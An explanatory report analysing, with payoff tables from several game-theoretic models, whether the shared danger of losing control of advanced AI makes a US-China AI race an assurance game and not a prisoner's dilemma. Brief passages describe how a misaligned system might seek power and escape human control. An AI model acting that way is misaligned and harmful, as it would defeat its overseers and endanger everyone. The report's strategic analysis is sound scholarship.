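# Whether Shared Catastrophic Risk Turns an AI Arms Race into an Assurance Game

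## The two games and why the difference matters

An AI arms race is a competition between states, usually taken to be the United States and China, to be first with the most capable artificial intelligence. Each state can race, by developing frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) at full speed, or restrain itself, by pausing or moving at a slower, safer pace. Researchers and company heads have warned that a sufficiently capable system might escape human control and harm everyone, including its makers. Many commentators nonetheless doubt that either state could hold back without losing out. They draw on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and argue that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

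A smaller group of writers thinks this is the wrong model. If racing could end in a disaster that ruins both states, a state might prefer not to race as long as it could count on its rival to hold back too. The race would then be an assurance game, which some call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, and mistrust would be the main obstacle to restraint. The two games require quite different treaties.

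### Reading a payoff table

In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson weighed whether Britain should extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, when Russia might build one there too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an essay on why states that want peace still arm against each other, quotes the memorandum as evidence that officials really do rank outcomes in the way that theorists suppose. Two countries with two moves each make four possible outcomes. A payoff table gives each outcome a cell, and the payoff is how good that outcome is for the player concerned. This is the table as Nicholson saw it from London:

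| | Russia does not build | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain does not build** | (missing from the memorandum) | Russia gains an offensive advantage; Britain is much worse off |
| **Britain builds** | Britain gains a defensive advantage, at considerable cost | The advantages cancel; Britain has spent the money but is otherwise no worse off |

A player's best response is the move that gives it the best outcome against a given move by the other player. If Russia builds, Britain's best response is to build too, because wasting money is better than being exposed. Nicholson concluded that the railway's advantages outweighed its disadvantages, but he never mentioned the case in which neither country built. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Without that case, we can't work out Britain's best response if Russia doesn't build.

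A pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, when neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. If Russia saw the matter as Britain did, it is an equilibrium for both to build. Whether it is also an equilibrium for neither to build depends on the missing cell, which would show whether Britain preferred to keep its money and a quiet frontier or to pay for a defensive advantage while Russia built nothing. Much of the argument over AI depends on the same comparison.

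*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that equilibrium analysis identifies the outcomes that would be stable given what the players want, but doesn't predict which move a player will choose. A stable outcome is also not necessarily a good one.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. For a state in an AI race they are:

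| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R, the reward for mutual restraint | S, the "sucker's payoff" for restraining alone |
| **State races** | T, the temptation to race alone | P, the punishment of a mutual race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Take the columns one at a time. If the rival restrains, racing brings T and restraint brings R, and T is larger. If the rival races, racing brings P and restraint only S, and P is larger. Racing wins either way, so the state need not even guess what its rival will do. The rival faces the same table and reasons in the same way, and both end up with P although both prefer R. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. (The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately: each does better by confessing whatever the other does, and both would do better if neither confessed.)

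Arms races have long been a stock example of the prisoner's dilemma. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict lists them among the model's most prominent uses: both sides would gain from disarming, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up. Writers on AI have adopted the example. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-theoretic scenarios, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates over autonomous weapons. A mutual limit brings a solid position without dominance, a mutual build-up leaves both sides clearly worse off, and holding back alone is worse still. The benchmark classifies races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, so one rivalry could contain both games, depending on what the two sides are deciding.

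*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the dilemma into algebra (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities). Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a positive number that stands for how intense the rivalry is:

security = own capability − (rivalry × rival's capability)

If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses while its rival races loses security, so each country does less safety work than would be best for the world. This reasoning is sound given the paper's formula, but the formula has no term for an accident that ruins both countries. The paper omits it on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, whereas misalignment (an AI system pursuing ends its makers did not intend) is a prospective one. A government that took the prospective risk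 seriously would have a different formula and might be playing a different game.

### The stag hunt

The other game began as a few lines in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of men set out to hunt a deer, which they can catch only if everyone stays at his post, and a hare runs past one of them. Rousseau had no doubt that the man would chase it. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) observes that the passage leaves much open, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and how likely the hunt is to succeed even if everyone does his part. Anyone who turns the story into a game has to choose those values.

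Jervis ranked the outcomes of the stag hunt and matched each to a situation between states. The best outcome for each hunter is to trap the stag together (R), which corresponds to states cooperating and disarming. The second best is to chase a rabbit while the others stay at their posts (T), which corresponds to being armed while others are disarmed. The third is for everyone to chase rabbits (P), which corresponds to an arms competition with a high risk of war. The worst is to stay at one's post while someone else chases a rabbit (S), which corresponds to being disarmed while others are armed. The ranking is therefore R > T > P > S. The prisoner's dilemma has the same ranking except that T is above R.

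That one swap changes the equilibria. If the rival shows restraint, restraint is now the best response, because R > T. If the rival races, racing is still the best response, because P > S. These two inequalities define an assurance game. It has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

Even when two governments both rank mutual restraint above every other outcome, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each does best to race if it expects the other to. Jervis explains why a hunter might distrust companions who share his first choice. They might misunderstand the situation, lose their self-control when they see a rabbit, or suspect another member of the group. Voicing these suspicions makes the problem worse by giving the others a reason to fear the speaker. The stakes also matter, since a hunter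 who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and strongly trusts the others.

States face problems that the hunters don't. A government cannot bind its successors, so a rival that sincerely prefers restraint this year may not after a change of leaders. States also seek resources and territory beyond their borders to protect what they have. And many steps a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others, which is the "security dilemma" of Jervis's title.

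### What an agreement has to do in each game

Suppose two states sign a pause and each knows for certain that the other is keeping it. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each would still do better by racing, so the agreement has to change the incentives, for instance by penalizing cheating heavily enough to bring T below R. That is hard between sovereign states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that companies and countries developing AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. It calls the dilemma a foundational barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce the rules, and looks to legal institutions for the remedy.

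In an assurance game, restraint is already the best response to restraint, so an agreement doesn't need penalties to make it attractive. The agreement only has to make each side confident that the other is holding back. Inspections would therefore serve a different purpose in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors' findings matter because they can trigger punishment, while in an assurance game, a credible finding that the rival is holding back is itself enough reason to do the same.

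The assurance game, or stag hunt, is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. The paper studies companies tempted to skimp on safety and identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation (R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (S), a smaller gain from exploiting the other's cooperation (T), and a larger loss when nobody cooperates (P). Jervis made much the same list for states four decades earlier.

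Repeated play, like shared danger, can move a race from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt, because each player can punish the other's cheating in a later round. Jervis thought that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma could be analysed in terms similar to the stag hunt. How far this helps with AI depends on the pace of progress. If development is so fast that one breakthrough settles the contest, there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make the problem more like a game played once.

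They also acknowledge what a table with two moves leaves out. Restraint comes in degrees, a developer may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and an agreement may be so vague that nobody can tell whether a party has broken it. The Effective Altruism Foundation adds that real states hold private information, bargain over long periods and can monitor each other to some extent. The table is still useful, but its results are only a starting point.

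### From hunters to AI developers

Formal models of AI races began with something closer to a race to the bottom. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1 and its score is its capability minus that level. The competitor with the highest score wins, and its probability of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it chose. The paper explains that cutting safety raises a competitor's chance of winning and so pushes the others to cut theirs.

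Askell and colleagues introduced the stag hunt to the discussion in 2019, mostly as a comparison. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) directly challenged the prisoner's dilemma view, arguing that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks) is a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues credit them and Young with shifting the debate away from the prisoner's dilemma, and credit Abraham and colleagues with combining both views in a single model.

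### A danger that falls on the builder too

A danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game only if it lowers T, the payoff of the state that races alone, below R, the payoff of mutual restraint. The familiar hazards of an arms race, such as expense and the risk of war between two armed camps, mostly lower P, the payoff when both race. They make the dilemma more wasteful but give neither state a reason to hold back when its rival does. A state that alone has a powerful new weapon will usually think itself safer for having it.

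Loss of control is supposed to be different because it would harm all states. The term means that an AI system acts outside human control in a way that its developers cannot reverse. Katzke and Futerman describe how it might happen. Developers may specify the system's goals badly, or the system may learn an inaccurate version of well-specified goals in training. A sufficiently intelligent system might also seek power as a means to almost any goal, even one that looks harmless. Experts disagree about how hard such a system would be to control, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

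Their argument concerns who would suffer. Nuclear weapons also threaten the world, but people have to decide to fire them, and the main danger to their owner is what a rival might do. An uncontrolled superintelligence could cause harm without any such decision. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of the great powers, which include the builder's own. Roussel and colleagues call the result a "public cost" that threatens both developer and rival, and they allow it to exceed everything a state could gain from a safe victory. Its expected size is roughly the probability of catastrophe that racing adds, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be. The loss is shared in the sense that it would harm both states, but one or both governments may not believe in the danger, and governments act on the danger they perceive.

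*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a different conclusion from the same shared danger. It models a race in which catastrophe would strike everyone and the winner takes nearly the whole prize. The catastrophic cost then appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting, so its size deters nobody. If the rival is going to race regardless, a state faces much of the danger whatever it does, so the danger tends to cancel between P and S in the payoff table. If the rival would restrain, the danger weighs on T but is largely absent from R, so it cannot cancel. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether mutual restraint is a real possibility.

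This report examines the claim that the danger of losing control of advanced AI can turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Because that danger falls on the state that races as well as on its rival, it can make each state prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. The report starts with what racing and restraint are worth, how much feared risk it takes to raise the payoff from mutual restraint (R) above the payoff from racing alone (T), and whether a bigger prize cancels the effect of a bigger danger. Mutual racing would remain an equilibrium even if R exceeded T, so the report then considers how much trust restraint needs, whether both governments fear the same thing, and whether restraint is easier where defence has the advantage over attack, as Jervis argued for weapons. Trust between rivals needs some basis, so the next topics are warning time and what inspectors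 could detect. After that, it covers the evidence from experiments and past arms control, and the case of the United States and China.

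## Setting out the payoffs of racing and restraint

Two states that both build AI as fast as they can might be in either game, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing chess as hard as they can at an event where every prize is for checkers. Similarly, we can't tell from how fast the United States and China are moving whether speed is in their interest. To find out, we have to write down what each of the four outcomes would be worth to a state and compare them.

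The order of the payoffs is enough to identify the game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a payoff table, shows that the table is a prisoner's dilemma, and then argues against that case. It warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, and the same caution applies to every table below. The order depends most on which outcomes are assumed to carry the danger, and on how much worse the danger gets when a second state joins the race.

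### First prize, second prize and a shared loss

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a simple model that makes a good starting point. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. These are the moves "restrain" and "race". Exactly one country will be first to build AGI. Four quantities settle the payoffs:

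- A is the value of being first, including new markets, influence over standards and military advantage.
- B is the value of coming second, which the other country gets by adopting the technology.
- x is the chance that a country still comes first if it restrains while its rival races. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the loss that both countries suffer if either of them races.

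Restraint in this model is not a halt. Both countries keep working towards AGI, and if both restrain, one of them eventually builds a less risky version. The loss c is also broader than loss of control, since it includes the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and instability between great powers. The model has no third move, such as sabotaging the rival's programme. A state's expected payoffs are:

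| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **State races** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and a state that shows restraint while its rival races still has a 30% chance of coming first (A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3). These numbers are invented, not RAND's estimates, and later sections reuse them.

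Leave the danger out for a moment. Two states moving at the same pace can each expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A state that races alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. The speed gain, g, is the difference:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.2 × 80 = 16

A state that restrains alone can expect 44, which is 16 less than it would get by matching its rival's pace. Now subtract the shared loss from every outcome in which somebody races:

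| Shared loss | R | T | P | S | Order | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 8 | 60 | 68 | 52 | 36 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 24 | 60 | 52 | 36 | 20 | R > T > P > S | Assurance game |

A state that races against a restrained rival gains 16 from speed. If the shared loss from the danger is 8, racing still leaves the state 8 better off. If the loss is 24, the state ends up with 52, when restraint would have given it 60. The game changes when the shared loss exceeds the speed gain of 16.

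If the rival races, a state still does better by racing too, because P exceeds S by exactly 16 in both rows. The rival has already brought the loss on both states, so holding back doesn't avoid it. However large c becomes, the danger in this model can give a state a reason to hold back only when its rival does too.

### Which outcomes carry the danger

Three hypothetical analysts agree on the prizes, the odds and the size of the loss, which they put at 24. They disagree only about which payoffs to subtract the loss from.

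| Where the loss of 24 falls | R | T | P | S | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On both states, whatever they do | 36 | 52 | 36 | 20 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| On both states, if either races | 60 | 52 | 36 | 20 | Match the rival |
| Only on a state that races | 60 | 52 | 36 | 44 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

In the first row, the danger is just as great when both states restrain as when they race. The loss is therefore the same whatever they choose, and it cancels out when their payoffs are compared, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. This row suits a reader who believes that restraint would do nothing to make AI safer.

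The last row makes the common mistake of applying the risk only to the winner. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models a race in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but every unsafe choice adds to the company's own risk of a setback, which only the winner faces when the race ends. This is a reasonable way to model a faulty product that ruins the firm behind it, but an AI system that escaped human control would also harm the states that had held back.

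Applying the private risk to that case overstates the value of restraint. In the example, the mistake raises the payoff from restraining alone from 20 to 44, which makes restraint the best move whatever the rival does. The payoff table then no longer shows a need for trust, even though a state that held back would be exposed to both its rival's victory and its rival's accident.

RAND's placement, in the middle row, fits loss of control much better, but it is also a strong assumption. It means both countries suffer the full loss if either races, even when the cautious country gets to AGI first with its less risky system. Suppose instead that the loss occurs only if a country that raced comes first. A lone racer comes first 70% of the time, so its expected loss is 70% of the full loss, and T rises from 52 to 59.2. S rises to 27.2. The game is still an assurance game because T remains below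 60, though only just, and S remains below P at 36.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

Abraham and colleagues also assume that the loss is the same whether one country races or both do, which they list among the model's limitations. The assumption makes sense if the first powerful system determines the outcome. *Claim*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the danger as a coin toss. If the first developer of a friendly AI can immediately control all other AI development, two racers toss the coin only once between them. Otherwise they toss it twice, and both tosses have to go well. If each toss has a 20% chance of catastrophe, one racer creates a 20% risk and two racers create a 36% risk. In the two-toss case, a state that responds to a race by racing makes its own destruction more likely, so holding back may be the better response.

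Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, allows for this by using three separate probabilities of catastrophe: p0 when nobody races, p1 when one state does and p2 when both do. (Gan's larger subject is how much monitoring a pause would need.) In his model, a catastrophe wipes out everything a state values. If there is no catastrophe, the state enjoys the value of survival, Y, and whatever share it holds of Z, the value of strategic control. A lone racer takes all the control and a lone restrainer gets none. When both states make the same move, each gets a share, which Gan writes as χ. A state that races also pays a development cost, here called k, and a state that restrains pays a smaller cost, d. In the letters used so far, his payoffs are:

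| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R = (1 − p0)(Y + χZ) − d | S = (1 − p1)Y − d |
| **State races** | T = (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − k | P = (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − k |

Gan sets survival at 1, control at 4, the share at one half, the cost of racing at 0.8 and the cost of restraint at 0.2. His probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The lone racer, for instance, gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. He chose these inputs for illustration, and says plainly that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. They produce a prisoner's dilemma, which he assumes throughout his main analysis. Putting higher probabilities into the same formulas produces three other games. Only the first row below is Gan's own:

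| One-racer risk (p1) | Two-racer risk (p2) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Restraint always best |

Once p1, the risk of catastrophe from a single racer, passes 0.34, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A lone racer's expected payoff is very sensitive to this risk because the racer stands to lose both survival and control, worth 5 together, while the state that held back stands to lose only survival, worth 1. Raising p1 also strengthens the case for racing when the other state races. In Gan's original numbers, a state gains 0.4 by racing back. When a lone racer is as dangerous as two, it gains 0.6, because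 racing back no longer adds to the risk.

Now leave the one-racer risk at 0.2 and raise only the risk from two racers. Above about 0.53, the result is Chicken, the game of two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants to drive straight on while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. A state in this position wants to be the only racer, and would rather hold back than join a race that the other has already started. The two equilibria have one state racing and the other restraining. (A third has both states choosing at random.)

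In Chicken, mutual restraint is unstable even though the danger is large, falls on both states and is known to both. A state that is certain its rival is holding back does better by racing. Each state also gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, perhaps by making commitments it can't easily undo. Inspections that would secure restraint in an assurance game could do harm here, since credible evidence that the rival has stopped would give the inspecting state a reason to race.

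The remaining game arises only when both risks are high. If the one-racer risk is 0.4, restraint becomes the best move whatever the rival does once the two-racer risk passes 0.6. Racing alone is too dangerous to be tempting, and joining a rival who is already racing adds so much risk that a state would still do better to hold back. Roussel and colleagues call a world in which both players find it rational to pause "Safe Harmony". Each state would need to judge the danger accurately, but it wouldn't need assurance that the other will show restraint.

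The payoffs depend on how much danger each racer adds, not just on how dangerous a race would be overall. A state does best to match its rival's restraint only if the danger from the first racer outweighs the advantage of racing alone. The extra danger from a second racer then determines whether a state should join a race that its rival has started.

Abraham and colleagues regard both Chicken and the always-restrain game as unrealistic, which is correct within their model. Chicken cannot arise there as long as the loss is positive, because a state that prefers to hold back against a racer will also prefer to hold back against a restrained rival. (They suggest that it could arise if the cautious country were likelier to come first and second place were worth more than first, but their payoff table doesn't support this.) Their conclusion depends on the loss being fixed, however, so it has little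 bearing on a world in which two states racing is more dangerous than one. Gan's scenario gives some reason to take that world seriously. Its simulated risks are much higher than those in his payoff table, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start of the planned pause. He finds that at that level of risk, the leading state would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance by its rival.

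### The argument that AI is not a prisoner's dilemma

Grace worked through several of these games in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. She begins with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Next comes a "suicide race", in which everyone loses their 10 if anybody builds. Nobody should build in that game, even if others do. Her third game mixes the two, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything and a 50% chance that the arms race goes on as usual:

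| | Other player doesn't build | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't build** | 0 | −10 |
| **Builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best move is now to do whatever the other does. Under the same rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and an assurance game from 45% to 90%. Above 90%, it is best not to build whatever the other player does. This is true even though a second builder adds no danger here, because the expected gain from building is then so small that it is less than the cost.

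*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, makes the argument more generally. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If only one side builds it, that side is certain to win the race. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first. The first system determines the outcome for both sides. Its makers lose control of it with some probability, in which case both sides get the payoff for doom. Otherwise, the winner gains a certain amount and the loser loses the same amount.

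Racing alone is then a gamble between winning and doom, and the state should compare its expected payoff with 0. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the gamble breaks even at a 10% chance of doom. If doom is 99 times as bad, it breaks even at 1%. At any risk above the break-even point but short of certainty, the game is a stag hunt.

The post replies to two people who reject the idea that states could agree to stop. One of them, Hunter Ash, claims that deterrence could work only for people who put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". He pictures a rival that builds the system in secret, keeps control of it and leaves the other side with no way to retaliate. That is a good reason to rank a mutual race above restraining alone (P > S), but this ranking holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, Ash would also have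 to show that a state should race when its rival does not. On the post's payoffs, a state should do so only if it can tolerate a 50% chance of doom, which requires doom to be no worse than winning is good.

The other opponent, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is harder to answer. He wrote in 2024 that an agreement would be extremely unstable because of the incentive to break out of it and the fear that others would do so. Even if the danger were great enough to remove the incentive, the fear could remain, and in an assurance game that fear is enough to keep a race going. The post's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and claims only that an agreement is feasible in game-theoretic terms.

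The argument is sound given its payoffs, but some of those payoffs favor its conclusion. It assumes that the first system determines the outcome, so a second racer never adds to the danger and the game can't be Chicken. In reply to a reader, the author agreed that the result changes if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom. At high enough risks, mutual restraint would then be the only equilibrium. The whole argument also depends on how the payoff for mutual restraint compares with the payoff for racing alone, so the payoff for mutual restraint needs closer examination.

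### What restraint and second place are worth

Gan's formulas include a probability of catastrophe even when nobody races, because restraint removes only some of the danger. He separates the danger of having a capable model in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops the second danger, but the first continues, though it shrinks as safety research progresses.

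Leaving that probability out can change the game. In the running example with c = 24, suppose that mutual restraint still exposes each state to an expected loss of 10. R falls from 60 to 50, which is below T at 52, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The result depends on how much loss racing adds, which here is 14, less than the speed gain of 16.

How much danger restraint removes also depends on what happens after it ends. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month mutual pause with continuing safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe to 7% if the first state to reach the final level of capability ends the danger from both programmes. If the slower state continues until it also reaches that level, the probability is 79%. Both figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts, but a government that expected the second result would see little reason to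 value the pause.

Analysts also tend to leave out the value of coming second, or to treat it as zero. In the running example with a shared loss of 18, if second place is worth 20, mutual restraint brings 60 and racing alone brings 58, so the game is an assurance game. If second place is worth nothing, the figures are 50 and 52, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gains less from speed when it has less to fear from coming second. If losing the race meant subjugation, and second place were worth −100, the gain from speed would rise to 40 and even a shared loss of 24 would leave a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a latecomer might instead profit from the first mover's efforts. If that made second place worth more than first, racing would have no appeal.

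On the LessWrong payoffs, by contrast, the fear of losing does not affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The results differ because restraint is defined differently in the two models. In the post, mutual restraint is a complete halt, so nobody loses the race, and a state that breaks the halt is sure to win. The loser's payoff therefore appears in neither R nor T. In RAND's model, mutual restraint is a slower race that somebody will still lose, and a state can lower its chance of losing by racing alone. The fear of losing is therefore an obstacle to an agreement that only slows development, but not to one that stops it, as long as the halt lasts.

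A footnote in the post describes one more possibility. If the gain from winning exceeds the harm from losing, and the risk of doom is low enough, both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Neither government would want an agreement, even if the other would keep it.

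## Finding how much feared risk is enough

In the running example, where first place is worth 100 and second place 20, the prisoner's dilemma became an assurance game once the shared loss passed 16. The same rule holds for any prizes and odds in RAND's payoff table. Take R, the payoff from mutual restraint, and subtract T, the payoff from racing alone:

R − T = c − (0.5 − x)(A − B) = c − g

The speed gain, g, is therefore the state's restraint threshold, the feared loss above which it will hold back if its rival does. Above this threshold, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

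### From a loss to a probability

Officials are unlikely to argue about whether the expected loss from racing is 14 or 18. They will argue about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Dividing the speed gain by the size of the catastrophe gives the probability that a state has to fear:

added probability needed = g ÷ size of the catastrophe

With a speed gain of 16, the answers are:

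| Size of the catastrophe | Compared with coming second instead of first | Added probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Equally bad | 20% |
| 160 | Twice as bad | 10% |
| 800 | Ten times as bad | 2% |

In the top row, racing alone raises a state's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. If a catastrophe would be only as bad for the state as slipping from first place to second, each percentage point of added danger cancels one point of added chance of winning, so 20 points cancel the whole gain. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, 2 points are enough.

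A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint without thinking disaster likely, as long as it thinks disaster would be much worse than defeat. Not every government will think so. One that regards domination by its rival as nearly as bad as extinction falls near the top of the table, and might accept a 15% risk that another government would consider reckless.

The percentages in the table are the risk that racing adds, so a government that puts the risk at 12% in a race and 5% under mutual restraint should compare the 7-point difference with them. The figures also rise with the reward for speed, and would be 45%, 22.5% and 4.5% if a lone racer had a 95% chance of coming first.

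### Why no loss is large enough to stop a race already under way

If the rival races, a country faces the same shared loss whether or not it races too, so racing is better by g however large the loss is. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium in RAND's model. A loss above a certain threshold makes restraint the better choice, but only if the rival also holds back.

Abraham and colleagues subtract the loss from whatever prize a state has won. It might seem more natural to assume that a catastrophe also destroys the prize, since nobody may be left to benefit from it. That assumption weakens the incentive to race back but doesn't remove it. If a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the speed gain matters only in the other 80% of cases, so its expected value falls from 16 to 12.8, and it would reach zero only if catastrophe were certain.

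Extra danger from the second racer does create a unilateral threshold, as in Gan's payoffs. For a state that values a catastrophe at 160, that threshold is again 10%. The state prefers to stay out if entering the race would add more than 10 percentage points to the risk its rival has already created.

### A race of many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns something from ordinary progress in AI. If each country picks a pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

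c > g + (rounds before AGI arrives × extra return per round from racing alone)

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so that an average of nine rounds pass before the round in which it arrives. If racing alone adds 1 to a country's payoff in each of those rounds, the restraint threshold rises from 16 to 25. If it instead lowers the payoff by 1 per round, perhaps because hasty products cause accidents and a public backlash, the threshold falls to 7. Modest commercial returns can therefore matter as much as the final prize when they accumulate over many rounds.

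The threshold falls much further if each country can see what the other did in the last round. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" policy, under which each country restrains itself until the other races and then races forever. A country that breaks the agreement then has a speed advantage for only one round, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives in that round. After that both countries race, and both suffer the shared loss whoever wins. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the threshold is therefore 10% of 16, or 1.6. This depends entirely on how fast the other country notices. If AGI were almost certain to arrive before it could respond, the threshold would be back at 16.

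### A model with a leader and a laggard

RAND's countries are equals. Roussel and colleagues, whose model appeared in May 2026, allow one state to be ahead. Each state decides whether to pause or to race for artificial superintelligence. Their preprint, which has not yet gone through peer review, describes the contest with four quantities:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and economic size. It is zero when the rivals are level.
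- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is the harm of a catastrophe, in units of a safe win. If C is 2 and the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −2.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is low, a small lead almost settles the race.

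Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, while a state which wins after pausing has no such risk. A rival's decision to race therefore harms a state only if the rival wins.

Racing also makes a state faster, which multiplies its odds of beating a paused rival by e^B, where B is the risk taken divided by technological uncertainty. With a risk of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.1, B is 1.5 and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the two states are otherwise equal, the one racing wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

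Let the winner take everything. The payoffs for each of two equal states are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | R = 0.5 | S = 0.1824 − 0.1226C |
| **State races** | T = 0.6949 − 0.1226C | P = 0.425 − 0.15C |

The lone racer's payoff, T, is its 82% chance of winning times the 85% chance that a win is safe, minus C times the 12.26% chance that it wins and loses control. R is larger than T once C exceeds about 1.6. Each state will therefore pause in return for the other's pause only if a catastrophe is worse than a safe defeat by more than about 1.6 times the value of winning.

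Unlike RAND's model, this one has a unilateral threshold, because a second racer adds to the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 12.3% with one racer and 15% with two. A state that stays out while its rival races therefore lowers the risk by less than 3 percentage points, and its own chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. It would accept that exchange only if it considered catastrophe at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

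### Four worlds

Each state has both thresholds, and their positions depend on who is ahead. Write ℓ for a state's chance of losing when both states make the same move. The appendix of the paper gives formulas that, with a 15% risk from racing, come to:

restraint threshold = (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × ℓ − 1

unilateral threshold = (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × ℓ − 1

Both thresholds rise with ℓ, so the state that expects to lose is the harder one to stop. It has the most to gain from cutting corners. Comparing the thresholds of the two states gives four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

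| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Trust is the assurance game. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma and also covers cases in which the leader would pause if the laggard did, but races because the laggard won't.

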